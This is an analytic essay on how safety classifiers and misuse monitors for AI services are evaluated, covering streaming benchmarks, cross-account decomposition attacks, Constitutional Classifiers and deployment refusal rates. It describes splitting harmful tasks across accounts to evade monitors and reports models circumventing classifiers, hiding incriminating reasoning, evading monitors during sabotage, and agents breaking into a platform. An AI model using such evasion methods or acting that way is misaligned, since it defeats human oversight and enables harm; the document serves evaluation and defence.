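Choi and colleagues argue that their F1 score already accounts for these refusals. Their F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests allowed, so it weights them equally however rare harmful requests are. If 100 of 10,000 tasks were harmful, then at the average AgentHarm rates, learning would stop about 24 more harmful tasks and refuse about 740 more harmless ones. It would probably refuse fewer harmless tasks in ordinary traffic, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are deliberately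 similar to its harmful ones.

The published figures pool the results from all eight request orders. A refusal rate of 17% could mean that all eight ended near 17%, or that four ended at 8% and four at 26%. A service receives its requests in only one order, so an operator needs to know the spread and the worst case as well as the average.

The stream also gives the system more help than a live service could. Its learning step uses a harmless counterpart for every harmful request. AgentHarm includes these counterparts, and for HarmBench the researchers had a language model write them in advance. The system also receives feedback after every interaction, whatever the verdict. Replacing the reviewer's assessments with the true labels changed the final F1 on HarmBench by at most 1.6 points, so the reviewer's mistakes matter less here than the fact that it reviews every interaction.

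### Daily reports of mistakes

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that learns only from its mistakes. In the simulation, a language model acts as the classifier and judges 50 or 60 requests a day for five to ten days. At the end of each day, it receives the correct labels for every request it got wrong and no others. A second model turns these corrections into general rules, and LiSA adds narrower rules where similar cases have different labels.

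A general rule affects decisions only after enough evidence has confirmed it. If s reports support a rule and c contradict it, LiSA describes the rule's unknown accuracy with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and uses the rule only if the distribution's 5% quantile is at least 0.55. Without contradictions, that quantile is

0.05^(1/(s + 1)),

which is 0.549 for four supporting reports and 0.607 for five. A rule therefore needs five supporting reports if nothing speaks against it.

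The researchers also flipped the labels of some reports at random. The table shows the final macro F1, averaged across three benchmarks. ReasoningBank is a competing memory system that applies general rules without first requiring evidence.

| System | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

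With 20% of reports flipped, LiSA without the evidence requirement scored only 0.854, so the requirement accounts for most of its resistance to noise.

This noise is easier to handle than real mistakes would be. With only two labels, flipping the label of a misclassified request restores the classifier's original verdict, so comparing each report with that verdict would expose every flipped one. In a live service, many mistaken reports would come from users who object to a correct refusal, and the simulation contains none of these. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may also be late, correlated or systematically wrong.

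The scores come from a fixed set of up to 500 separate requests per benchmark, which the system classifies again after each daily update and never learns from. They measure how good the classifier has become by day ten, but leave out its mistakes on the stream itself, including those on the first day, when LiSA had no memory and users got the unimproved classifier.

### A success rate that counts only attacks

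*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier with a novelty detector that flags requests unlike its training data. The classifier updates itself on each request flagged. In the paper's test, it took a median of two updates to reach its best "defense success rate" on a new type of attack, while Llama Guard took four.

The defense success rate is the share of attacks that the classifier labels unsafe, measured on 50 held-out attacks of each type. This is recall, so a classifier that labeled every request unsafe would score 100%. The stream also consists only of attacks, so nothing in it penalizes a classifier for learning to do this.

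To check for this, the researchers measured F1 on 954 ordinary prompts, 314 safe and 640 unsafe. AdaptiveGuard scored about 85% after its updates. If this F1 is for the unsafe class, as is usual, flagging all 954 prompts would score 80.3%, only about five points lower. A version that updated all its parameters caught 100% of the held-out attacks but had an F1 of 80.0%, which suggests that it had learned to flag almost any prompt. The false positive rate on the 314 safe prompts would show whether it had, and would be a better headline figure to report alongside recall.

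The stream also omits the hardest step, which is telling attacks from ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues kept only the 992 of 1,050 attacks that their novelty detector had recognized, so none of the updates in the experiment came from ordinary prompts. The detector's precision of 96.8% in an earlier test implies that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At these rates, if attacks made up 1% of live traffic, more than three quarters of the updates would come from ordinary prompts.

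### Causal decisions and causal updates

A test can be strict about what a classifier learns and still never score the decisions that users would have experienced.

| Test | Requests that count toward the score | What the classifier learns from | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | The stream itself, week by week | Its own verdicts on earlier weeks | Hindsight in the dates and probably in the threshold |
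| Choi and colleagues, stream test | The stream itself, near its end | A review of every earlier request | Unrealistically complete feedback |
| Kim and colleagues | A fixed separate set, after each day | Reports of all earlier mistakes | No score for the live decisions |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed separate sets, after each update | Each attack, once judged | No score for the live decisions; attacks selected beforehand |

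Only Membrane's stream test is causal throughout, since both its verdicts and its updates depend on earlier requests alone. JailbreaksOverTime is causal in its training and its scores, but probably not in its final allow-or-block decisions, because these depend on the threshold. LiSA and AdaptiveGuard are causal only in their updates. None of these systems learned from the prompts in its separate test set, so there is no leak like the one in memories built from a whole log. The test-set results instead measure how well the classifier performs after a certain amount of learning. Recording the verdicts on the stream as well would take hardly any extra work.

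### Feedback that exists only for some decisions

All four tests supply feedback that a real service would lack or get only in part. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes delay from selection. A delay unrelated to the verdict or the label only makes the measured performance out of date. But if the verdict or the label affects which labels ever arrive, the measurement is biased, and waiting longer doesn't remove the bias.

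Safety classifiers have the second problem both when they block a request and when they allow one. A blocked request never produces a response, so nobody learns whether the model would have refused it anyway. A reviewer can still judge the wording of the request, but the monitor in JailbreaksOverTime, which starts from harmful responses, would have no response to examine. When the classifier allows a harmful request, the model responds, but the person who wanted the answer has little reason to report it.

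Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. The classifier blocks 60 of them, and third parties report 10 of the other 40. Reviewers who see only blocked and reported requests count 70 harmful ones and calculate a recall of 86%, although the true figure is 60%. If the classifier then trains on what the reviewers saw, it learns little about the 30 harmful requests it missed and nobody reported.

Random audits of allowed requests correct this bias, but they need many labels when harm is rare. A sample of 1,000 allowed requests would contain 0.4 harmful ones on average. A more efficient audit reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring allowed requests and a random 1% of the rest, counting each harmful request in the random part as 100. If 30 of the 40 missed requests are in the high-scoring group, this gives the correct total of 40 on average. But about nine audits in ten would find none of the other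 ten and give an estimate of 30, while most of the remaining audits would give 130. Operators would have to combine many audits to tell whether a classifier that keeps learning is getting better.

An operator could have the model answer a small random share of blocked requests and show the responses only to reviewers. This works for chat, where the answer can stay on the server. An agent's actions would have to run in a separate copy of the environment, where their results may differ from those in the real one.

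## Simulated traffic with harm spread over many accounts

Audits like these work only if a reviewer can recognize a harmful request by reading it. Suppose a harmful task requires three pieces of help, and three accounts each ask for a different one. Ordinary programmers also make each of these requests, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will approve all three, as will a classifier without memory. Someone can see the harm only by reading the requests together.

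A classifier that does this has to remember earlier requests, from all accounts if possible. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, write its decision on request qₜ as

F(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where Hₜ₋₁ = {q₁, …, qₜ₋₁}.

A classifier with memory can give the same request different verdicts after different histories, so a tester can't score each request separately. Its recall and false positive rate (FPR) also depend on the surrounding traffic. Harmless requests can fill the memory and hide an attack, which lowers recall. Attacks can make similar harmless requests look suspicious, which raises the FPR. A tester can measure an ordinary classifier's FPR on harmless requests alone, but has to run a classifier with memory on the whole mixed stream.

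### From a suspicion score to a refusal

Brown and colleagues built a monitor for tasks divided over accounts. Each request reaches it together with the conversation so far, and the monitor takes up to four steps:

1. Score. An ordinary monitor, the language model GPT-4.1 mini with a safety prompt, rates the conversation's suspiciousness from 0 to 1.
2. Embed. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts.
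3. Assign. The program compares this list with the center of each cluster of earlier conversations, whichever accounts they came from. If the nearest center is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster and shifts its center slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
4. Escalate, in rare cases. This happens if the request's own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set limit. A language model then reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier entries in the cluster and allows or refuses it.

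Comparing with cluster centers keeps the monitor fast, because the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of clusters. Regrouping all earlier conversations at every request would take time proportional to the square of their number.

Every step is causal. The score and the embedding depend only on the conversation so far, the clusters contain only what has already arrived, and the researchers tuned the escalation thresholds on held-out data. In the following invented example, the monitor escalates when the three highest scores in a cluster add up to more than 1.2.

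| Request | Account | Score | Cluster | Three highest scores in cluster, summed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, attacker | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | allow |
| 2 | B, harmless | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | allow |
| 3 | C, attacker | 0.40 | 1 | 0.85 | allow |
| 4 | D, harmless | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 | allow |
| 5 | E, attacker | 0.50 | 1 | 1.35 | escalate, then refuse |

The monitor can refuse request 5, but the service has already answered requests 1 and 3. A tester who built the clusters from the complete log would find a sum of 1.35 at request 1 and credit the monitor with stopping the campaign at the start. The harmless request 4 would also go to the second language model, which might refuse it.

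### Ten or a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one

The attacks in the test are 50 cybersecurity tasks from public hacking exercises, with each task split across several accounts. The test's policy forbids these tasks but allows ordinary software work and defensive security. The researchers don't claim that real services should refuse such exercises.

The researchers made each stream by inserting the attacks at random into recorded harmless conversations, mostly from coding agents and web tasks. Harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to one, for instance 27,200 to 272. They ran the test five times, each time with a fresh sample of harmless conversations. The repeats show how much the results depend on the harmless conversations, but they add no new attacks, so each of the 50 tasks still accounts for two percentage points of recall.

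As before, a campaign counts as caught if the monitor denies at least one request, and the FPR is calculated per harmless conversation. Time to detection is the number of turns the attacker completes before the monitor flags a harmful one. It is zero if the monitor denies the first harmful turn, and equals the campaign's full length if the monitor misses the campaign.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaign recall | FPR per conversation |
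|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | with memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | with memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | with memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Memory helps at both ratios. The ordinary monitor judges each conversation separately, so apart from sampling noise, its recall and FPR at a given threshold don't depend on how much harmless traffic surrounds the attacks. The monitor with memory does get worse as harmless traffic grows. It catches about 85% of campaigns with an FPR of around 3% at 10 to one, but needs an FPR of 4.3% to catch as many at 100 to one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage narrows when harmless traffic becomes very large. The advantage is still substantial at 100 to one, but harmful traffic is probably much rarer than that on many services, and the experiment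 doesn't show whether any advantage would remain. An FPR of 4.3% at 100 to one also means refusals in about 1,170 of the 27,200 harmless conversations.

The table also shows settings that looked good after the run, whereas an operator would have to pick one before the traffic arrived.

The paper's claim of roughly 30% earlier detection is harder to interpret. At 100 to one, the time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps with memory and 37.2 for an ordinary monitor with 68.3% recall. The researchers label these figures TTD₉₉, which presumably means the 99th percentile. If so, they describe the slowest cases rather than typical ones. The monitor with memory missed 15% of campaigns and the ordinary one missed 32%, and each missed campaign's full length counts as its detection time. The 99th percentile therefore probably falls among missed campaigns for both monitors. In that case, the 30% difference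 reflects which long campaigns each monitor missed more than how quickly it caught the others. The median time for campaigns that both monitors caught would be more informative.

For about 99% of requests, the monitor with memory took barely longer than the ordinary one, because the second language model read only the escalated requests. That figure is an average over all traffic, so a security engineer whose harmless work often looks suspicious could have much more than 1% of their requests delayed.

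### A caught campaign with most of its requests answered

Campaign recall can be high even when recall per request is very low. Suppose ten campaigns each contain 40 harmful requests. In nine of them, the monitor denies only request 31, and it misses the tenth completely.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Campaign recall | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Request recall | 9 of 400, or 2.25% |
| Average time to detection | 31 requests |
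| Requests answered if the other accounts carry on | 391 of 400 |
| Requests answered if the first denial stops the whole campaign | 310 of 400 |

The last two rows differ because of what the operator does after an alarm. Refusing one request doesn't stop the other accounts. To stop the campaign, the operator would have to suspend every account in the cluster, and some of these may belong to harmless users with similar requests. Brown and colleagues report that when a divided task stayed within one conversation, an ordinary monitor caught it on average while the attacker was still gaining access, but attackers who spread the task over accounts could carry out essentially the whole exploit before being detected. These results only cover the period up to the first detection. A test could also report the total number of harmful requests answered per campaign, including those answered after detection,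 which corresponds to exposure in the intervention tests.

Long campaigns are also easier to catch by chance, because each request gives the monitor another opportunity to raise an alarm. A monitor that denies each harmful request with an independent probability of 3% catches 70% of campaigns with 40 requests. The FPR doesn't rise with campaign length in this way when testers count harmless conversations one by one. A monitor that refused 1.47% of all conversations at random would catch about 7% of campaigns with five conversations each, but 77% of campaigns with 100. The attacks in the example stream average about five conversations per task if its 272 conversations cover all 50 tasks. Chance therefore can't explain recalls of 55% and 65.8%, but campaign recall from tests with much longer campaigns would need to be compared with the recall of random refusals.

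### Scenarios and users as units

Other tests of divided misuse use smaller, separate streams. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents CSTM-Bench, which has two versions of 54 scenarios each. In each version, 26 scenarios contain an attack spread over several sessions, 14 contain ordinary harmless work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals. The second version rewords the attack sessions so that each looks more innocent on its own. The same language model judged the scenarios from three kinds of input.

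| What the model reads | Attacks caught | Attacks caught after rewording | Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log, once at the end | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A memory of up to 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The best feature of this design is that it reports separate false-positive rates for ordinary and attack-like scenarios. The full-log reader flagged none of the ordinary scenarios and half of the attack-like ones, a difference that a combined rate of 25% would hide. But the samples are small. Zero in 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and Azarafrooz advises readers to treat every figure as directional.

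It is also unclear why the memory did better than the full log. Azarafrooz suggests that the memory leaves out harmless material that would distract the model. However, no attack scenario in the first version has more than 40 messages, so a limit of 50 entries leaves nothing out unless the memory splits messages into several entries. The improvement might instead come from the order of the entries, from merging similar ones, or from the different prompt given to the model.

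CSTM-Bench is supposed to measure whether a reader detects the attack before its final harmful step. But each reader gives only one verdict per scenario, and when it flags an attack, the test program marks every harmful message as detected, including the earliest. The score for timely detection therefore equals recall in every row of the results. The full-log reader gives its verdict only after the last message, so it couldn't have stopped anything.

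Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, follow one user ID across sessions. For each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components of known harmful tasks they supplied, using a list written by experts. This gives a row of zeros and ones, vⱼ, for session j. The user's inventory after t sessions is

Vₜ = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₜ,

so a component stays in the inventory once any session has supplied it. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set share of the components of some harmful task.

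The test covers 336 scenarios, and the published percentages exactly fit a split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless ones. Assuming that split, judging each session separately caught 75 harmful users and wrongly flagged three harmless ones. Selecting the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions caught 121 and wrongly flagged seven. Magnet caught 126 and wrongly flagged six, for a per-user recall of 75% and false positive rate of 3.6%. Combining sessions clearly helps, but Magnet caught only five more harmful users than the message selection did. Some of the "harmless" scenarios are failed attack attempts, which an operator might well want to flag.

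The order of the sessions doesn't affect Magnet's final inventory, so the test needs no timeline and doesn't measure time to detection. The inventory can only grow, like the running maximum of a classifier's scores, so wrong additions accumulate in long-lived accounts. Suppose each harmless session has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly adding a given component. After 1,000 sessions, 63% of harmless users would have that component in their inventory, and 25% would have all three components of a three-part task. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attack histories and found little change in F1. This tests whether attackers remain visible among harmless sessions, but not whether harmless users stay below the threshold for years.

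*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the service can link all of a user's queries to that user. The test draws a harmful or harmless user and samples between 10 and 400 of that user's queries. For harmful users, the researchers vary the share of queries that are harmful. The monitor keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious queries, and a language model reads them and labels the user.

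AUROC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a version of Llama Guard trained on similar attacks. A memory helps more if the model that reads it can combine the evidence. Precision still fell considerably when harmful queries made up a small share of a harmful user's traffic. The test also gives one verdict per sampled history, so it doesn't measure whether the monitor would have flagged the user before the harmful task was complete.

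| Test | Traffic in one stream | Unit for recall | Unit for FPR | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2026) | Attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations | Campaign | Conversation | Attacker's turns |
| CSTM-Bench | One scenario with at most one attack | Scenario | Scenario | In name only |
| Magnet | One user's sessions | User | User | None |
| Covert-misuse benchmark (2025) | 10 to 400 queries from one user | User | User | None |

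The recall figures from these tests can't be ranked together. A monitor that flags 3% of harmless users may refuse far fewer than 3% of conversations, because most users have many conversations. Only the 2026 stream requires a monitor to track harmful and harmless accounts in the same limited memory, which is the main difficulty when the monitor has no data on which accounts belong together.

### What the simulated streams leave out

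Random insertion does not reproduce real arrival times. At a service with a million conversations a day, 27,200 conversations would arrive in about 39 minutes. A week-long campaign would be spread over seven million conversations, and the monitor would have to keep its clusters for the whole week or lose the early evidence. Brown and colleagues found that the memory needed grew in proportion to the number of clusters. A real attacker might also send requests in bursts, which would be easier to connect than randomly inserted ones. The simulation could be too easy or too hard, depending on the campaign. Testers could measure the effect of timing by keeping the same conversations and varying only when they arrive.

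The harmless traffic is probably too easy to tell from the attacks. Recorded coding sessions include few groups like a class of 200 students who all work on the same security exercise. Their requests would resemble one another, come from many accounts and look moderately suspicious, the pattern that makes the monitor escalate. The prompt for its second language model includes a warning that the test's policy can block legitimate defensive work. In CSTM-Bench, all three readers flagged attack-like harmless scenarios more often than ordinary ones, so a false positive rate measured only on ordinary traffic is likely to understate how often such users would be wrongly flagged.

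*TwinGate* deals with part of this problem. Its dataset of 3.62 million requests has no account information. It includes about 250,000 harmless tasks divided into parts by the same language models that divided the harmful ones, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognizing divided tasks or the style of the model that divided them. All parts of a task stay in the same split, so the test tasks are new to the classifier. TwinGate recognized more than 76% of malicious intents with an FPR below 0.2%. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by collecting 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions as the attack requests and measuring refusals of these separately from refusals of unrelated traffic.

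Attackers who adapt are the hardest part to simulate. The campaigns in Brown and colleagues' streams don't respond to the monitor's decisions. In a separate exercise, six testers who could see the monitor's internal scores and clusters spent two months attacking successive versions of it, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They found that one attack could be spread across neighboring clusters, and that ambiguous old entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers then changed the monitor to consult several related clusters and to keep fewer duplicates.

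The monitor flagged 82% of the sessions in which testers tried to mislead its second language model. It also caught repeated jailbreaks unrelated to divided tasks, because testers reused similar attempts under different accounts. These results support sharing memory across accounts, but they don't measure recall in the mixed streams. The testers could reset the memory, and the published stream results come from recorded attacks.

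The rewording in CSTM-Bench is also a limited form of adaptation. It targeted the model that reads one session at a time, so the memory reader's score of 19 out of 26 doesn't measure its recall against an attacker who targets the memory. TwinGate's developers simulated adaptive attacks on their own system and report a success rate of 18%. An attacker with more attempts or a better method could succeed more often. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that no causal rule, however good the classifier, can use the link between accounts that pool their answers if nothing the service observes reveals it.

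## What deployed classifiers report

Live traffic includes requests from the students and security teams that simulated streams leave out, in their real proportions. However, it is unlabeled, so an operator can count how often a classifier flags live requests, but not how many harmful requests it misses.

In shadow mode, the classifier judges live traffic and the service records its verdicts without acting on them. The classifier can't use later text because that text doesn't exist yet. As in a replay, though, the operator has to set the threshold beforehand and can't observe what users would do after a block.

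### What a flag rate measures

Write π for the base rate and R for recall. Then

flag rate = πR + (1 − π) × FPR.

In the example of one million requests with 100 harmful ones, π is 0.01%. A classifier with an FPR of 0.1% flags 0.109% of this traffic if its recall is 90%, and 0.100% if its recall is zero. When harm is this rare, the flag rate is close to the FPR whatever the recall, so the operator can infer almost nothing about recall from it.

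The approximation fails when harmful requests are about as common as flags. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of requests. If 0.01% of the traffic is harmful, the FPR is between 0.04% and 0.05%. If 0.05% is harmful, every flag could be correct and the FPR could be zero. Reviewers can determine the FPR by reading the flagged requests, since there are only 500 per million.

### Four figures from four populations

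Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) is the usual starting point for comparisons. It describes two classifiers, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the model's output. At every token, the output classifier gives a score that predicts whether the full response will be harmful, and the service stops the response when a score crosses the threshold. A language model writes the training conversations from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

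The results come from different sets of data, and one of them comes from a different system.

| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts |
| Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service |
| Computing cost rose by 23.7% | An estimate from 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai |
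| No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of attacks | An earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic |

These results therefore do not show that any single classifier both withstood 3,000 hours of attacks and rarely bothered harmless users. The system in the first three rows also covered only chemical weapons.

The 0.38-point increase corresponds to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement, the difference between the refusal rates with and without the classifiers was not statistically significant. But if the classifiers simply blocked 19 conversations that the model would have answered, the increase is real, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

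The cost estimate uses Anthropic's public prices per token and assumes the classifiers read each output once, after it is finished. It therefore doesn't measure the cost of running a classifier during streaming.

The jailbreak figure also comes mainly from finished outputs, so Sharma and colleagues checked separately whether the alarms came early enough. The system blocked 96.70% of 10,000 attacks. For attacks that only the output classifier stopped, they cut the response at the first alarm and had a language model judge whether the text before the cut was harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attacks. Even if every unblocked attack succeeded, harmful text would have reached the user in at most about 4.5% of attacks. This check supports a much stronger conclusion than a recall figure alone could, although it relies on a language model's judgment of what counts as harmful.

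The thresholds may make these figures slightly optimistic. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak data while keeping false positives on two sets of harmless prompts within fixed limits. They don't describe using a separate set of jailbreaks to choose them.

A fault during the attacks on the prototype shows why a test should include the whole service. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier raised an alarm. Replaying the classifier's scores would not have revealed the error, because every alarm was in the right place.

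### One average, several groups of users

Sharma and colleagues also measured false positives on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The rate was 1.50% on questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% on the much harder specialist questions from GPQA. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of the exchanges in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused.

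These differences barely affect the average over all traffic because chemists are a small part of it. If one conversation in 1,000 resembled a GPQA question, blocking 26% of those conversations would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. An operator could report a rate below 0.1% while making the service nearly useless for some people who need it for work.

Larger classifiers had fewer false positives on both sets at the same robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors to limited understanding of chemistry. That is plausible, but an operator still needs a separate false-positive rate for each group that works close to the forbidden subject. Exam questions give a first indication of the rate for chemists, although real chemists may ask quite different things.

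### A cheaper classifier in front

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, puts a linear probe in front of the larger classifier. The probe scores each token with a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already calculated. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate model with four billion parameters.

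When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe's score is a moving average over past tokens, so it uses no look-ahead. In the offline comparison, the researchers used the test set to choose the weights for combining classifiers, but equal weights did almost as well for this pair.

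In a shadow test on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the probe's escalations. Like the second check in FreoStream, the second stage can cancel the probe's alarms but can't catch what the probe misses.

The paper describes this test somewhat inconsistently. The main text calls it a shadow deployment, but according to the caption of a comparison chart, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* refers to one month of deployment. Whether it was a shadow deployment matters because users who are actually blocked may try again and set off further alarms.

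| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found by red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

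A full classifier reads only about one exchange in 18, which greatly reduces the cost. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model.

The improvement in refusals is much less certain. Anthropic calls the 0.05% an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the older figure is an increase in refusals per conversation and the newer one is a share of queries. If conversations had eight queries each and no conversation had more than one flag, 0.05% of queries would be 0.4% of conversations. The systems also cover different subjects, because the newer one includes biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. The table uses the same unit throughout. It shows refusals falling by about a third from the first system to the last, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the last one.

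Anthropic's post also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries. The two rates are nearly the same if harmful queries are much rarer than one in 2,000. The paper doesn't publish the share of flags that were correct, which would show how much the rates differ.

The researchers set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. Both rates were below the target, but other traffic could push them above it. The paper also reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but it gives no figure, so chemists can't tell from the 0.05% refusal rate whether the new system refuses fewer of their harmless requests than the old one.

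### Rates published in 2026

Developers' 2026 publications contain several rates from safeguards and monitors, but the rates have different units and don't measure the same thing.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but adds safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 is open only to vetted partners. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it, so a false positive gives the user a weaker answer rather than none. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had tuned these safeguards to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

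Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports an early figure from Anthropic that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session may contain many requests, and the figure includes correct flags, so the FPR per request could be far lower, though it was probably far higher for some subjects. A tester who publishes as seconds0 put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 (36%). It blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The 36% means little because it depends on how many questions the tester took from each subject. The rates by subject are more informative, but they come from a small, unreviewed test at one point in time.

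Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. This is good news for students and doctors, but the figure should be reported with the classifier's recall on the same test, because switching the classifier off would have reduced fallbacks by 100%.

A policy change can also affect the flag rate. When an operator allows a whole category of requests, flags fall even if the classifier is no more accurate than before. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, Claude Opus 5's safeguards allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in compiled programs. The safeguards use a probe followed by a classifier, as in the earlier system.

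| Published figure | What the percentage or ratio counts |
|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++: 0.05% | Flagged queries, among all queries |
| Fable 5: under 5% | Sessions with a fallback, among all sessions |
| Fable 5 update: about 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks, compared with before |
| Opus 5: under 0.01% | Detected unwanted actions by the model, among monitored completions in internal use |
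| GPT-6 Astra: roughly half | Flags for serious misbehavior in simulated tasks, compared with its predecessor |

None of these figures measures recall on real traffic, and only the first comes close to measuring a false-positive rate. The Opus 5 figure, from Anthropic's system card for that model, covers attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and some rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. It includes only the actions that monitoring caught, so if monitoring missed half of them, the true rate was twice the reported one.

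The last row comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which gives neither a false-positive rate nor a recall for a real-time classifier. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and other tests in the overview support this. But the overview also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, so the drop in flags could overstate the drop in misbehavior. For example, if the older model misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80, while the newer one misbehaved in 80 and the monitor caught 40, flags would fall by half but misbehavior by only a fifth.

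In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Testing the safeguards from that time was the right choice, because later versions could have been updated in response to the attack. But one incident isn't enough to estimate recall, and a recording can't show what the agents would have tried after they were first blocked.

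### No harm found in 10,000 requests

To estimate recall on live traffic, an operator has to look for harmful requests among those the classifier let through. Suppose that in the million-request example, reviewers confirm that 90 flagged requests are harmful, then read 10,000 random unflagged requests and find nothing harmful.

The calculation is the same as for an FPR claim with no false alarms. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.03% of the unflagged requests could still be harmful, or about 300 in the million. The audit therefore shows only that

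recall ≥ 90 / (90 + 300) ≈ 23%.

The true recall in the example is 90%, since the classifier missed ten of 100. Reviewers can't distinguish it from a much worse classifier with an audit of this size. With ten misses in the traffic, they have a 90% chance of finding none. If the classifier had caught the same 90 but missed 100, its recall would be 47%, and reviewers would still have a 37% chance of finding no misses.

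Increasing the sample size helps only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier missed at most ten harmful requests, reviewers would have to read about 240,000 unflagged requests and find no harmful ones. If there are ten misses, a sample that large has only about a 7% chance of containing none of them, so this test would usually fail to confirm 90% recall for a classifier that has it.

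Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one in 10,000 harmless requests as harmful, the estimate scaled up from the sample will include about 100 misses that never happened, ten times the true number. At this base rate, the labels have to be more accurate than most human labels are, so a second reviewer should check every request labeled harmful.

### Reading the most suspicious requests first

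Reviewers find more of the missed harm when they start with the highest-scoring unflagged requests, as in the audits of classifiers that keep learning. In a staged system, the exchanges that the probe escalated and the second stage cleared are an obvious group to review first.

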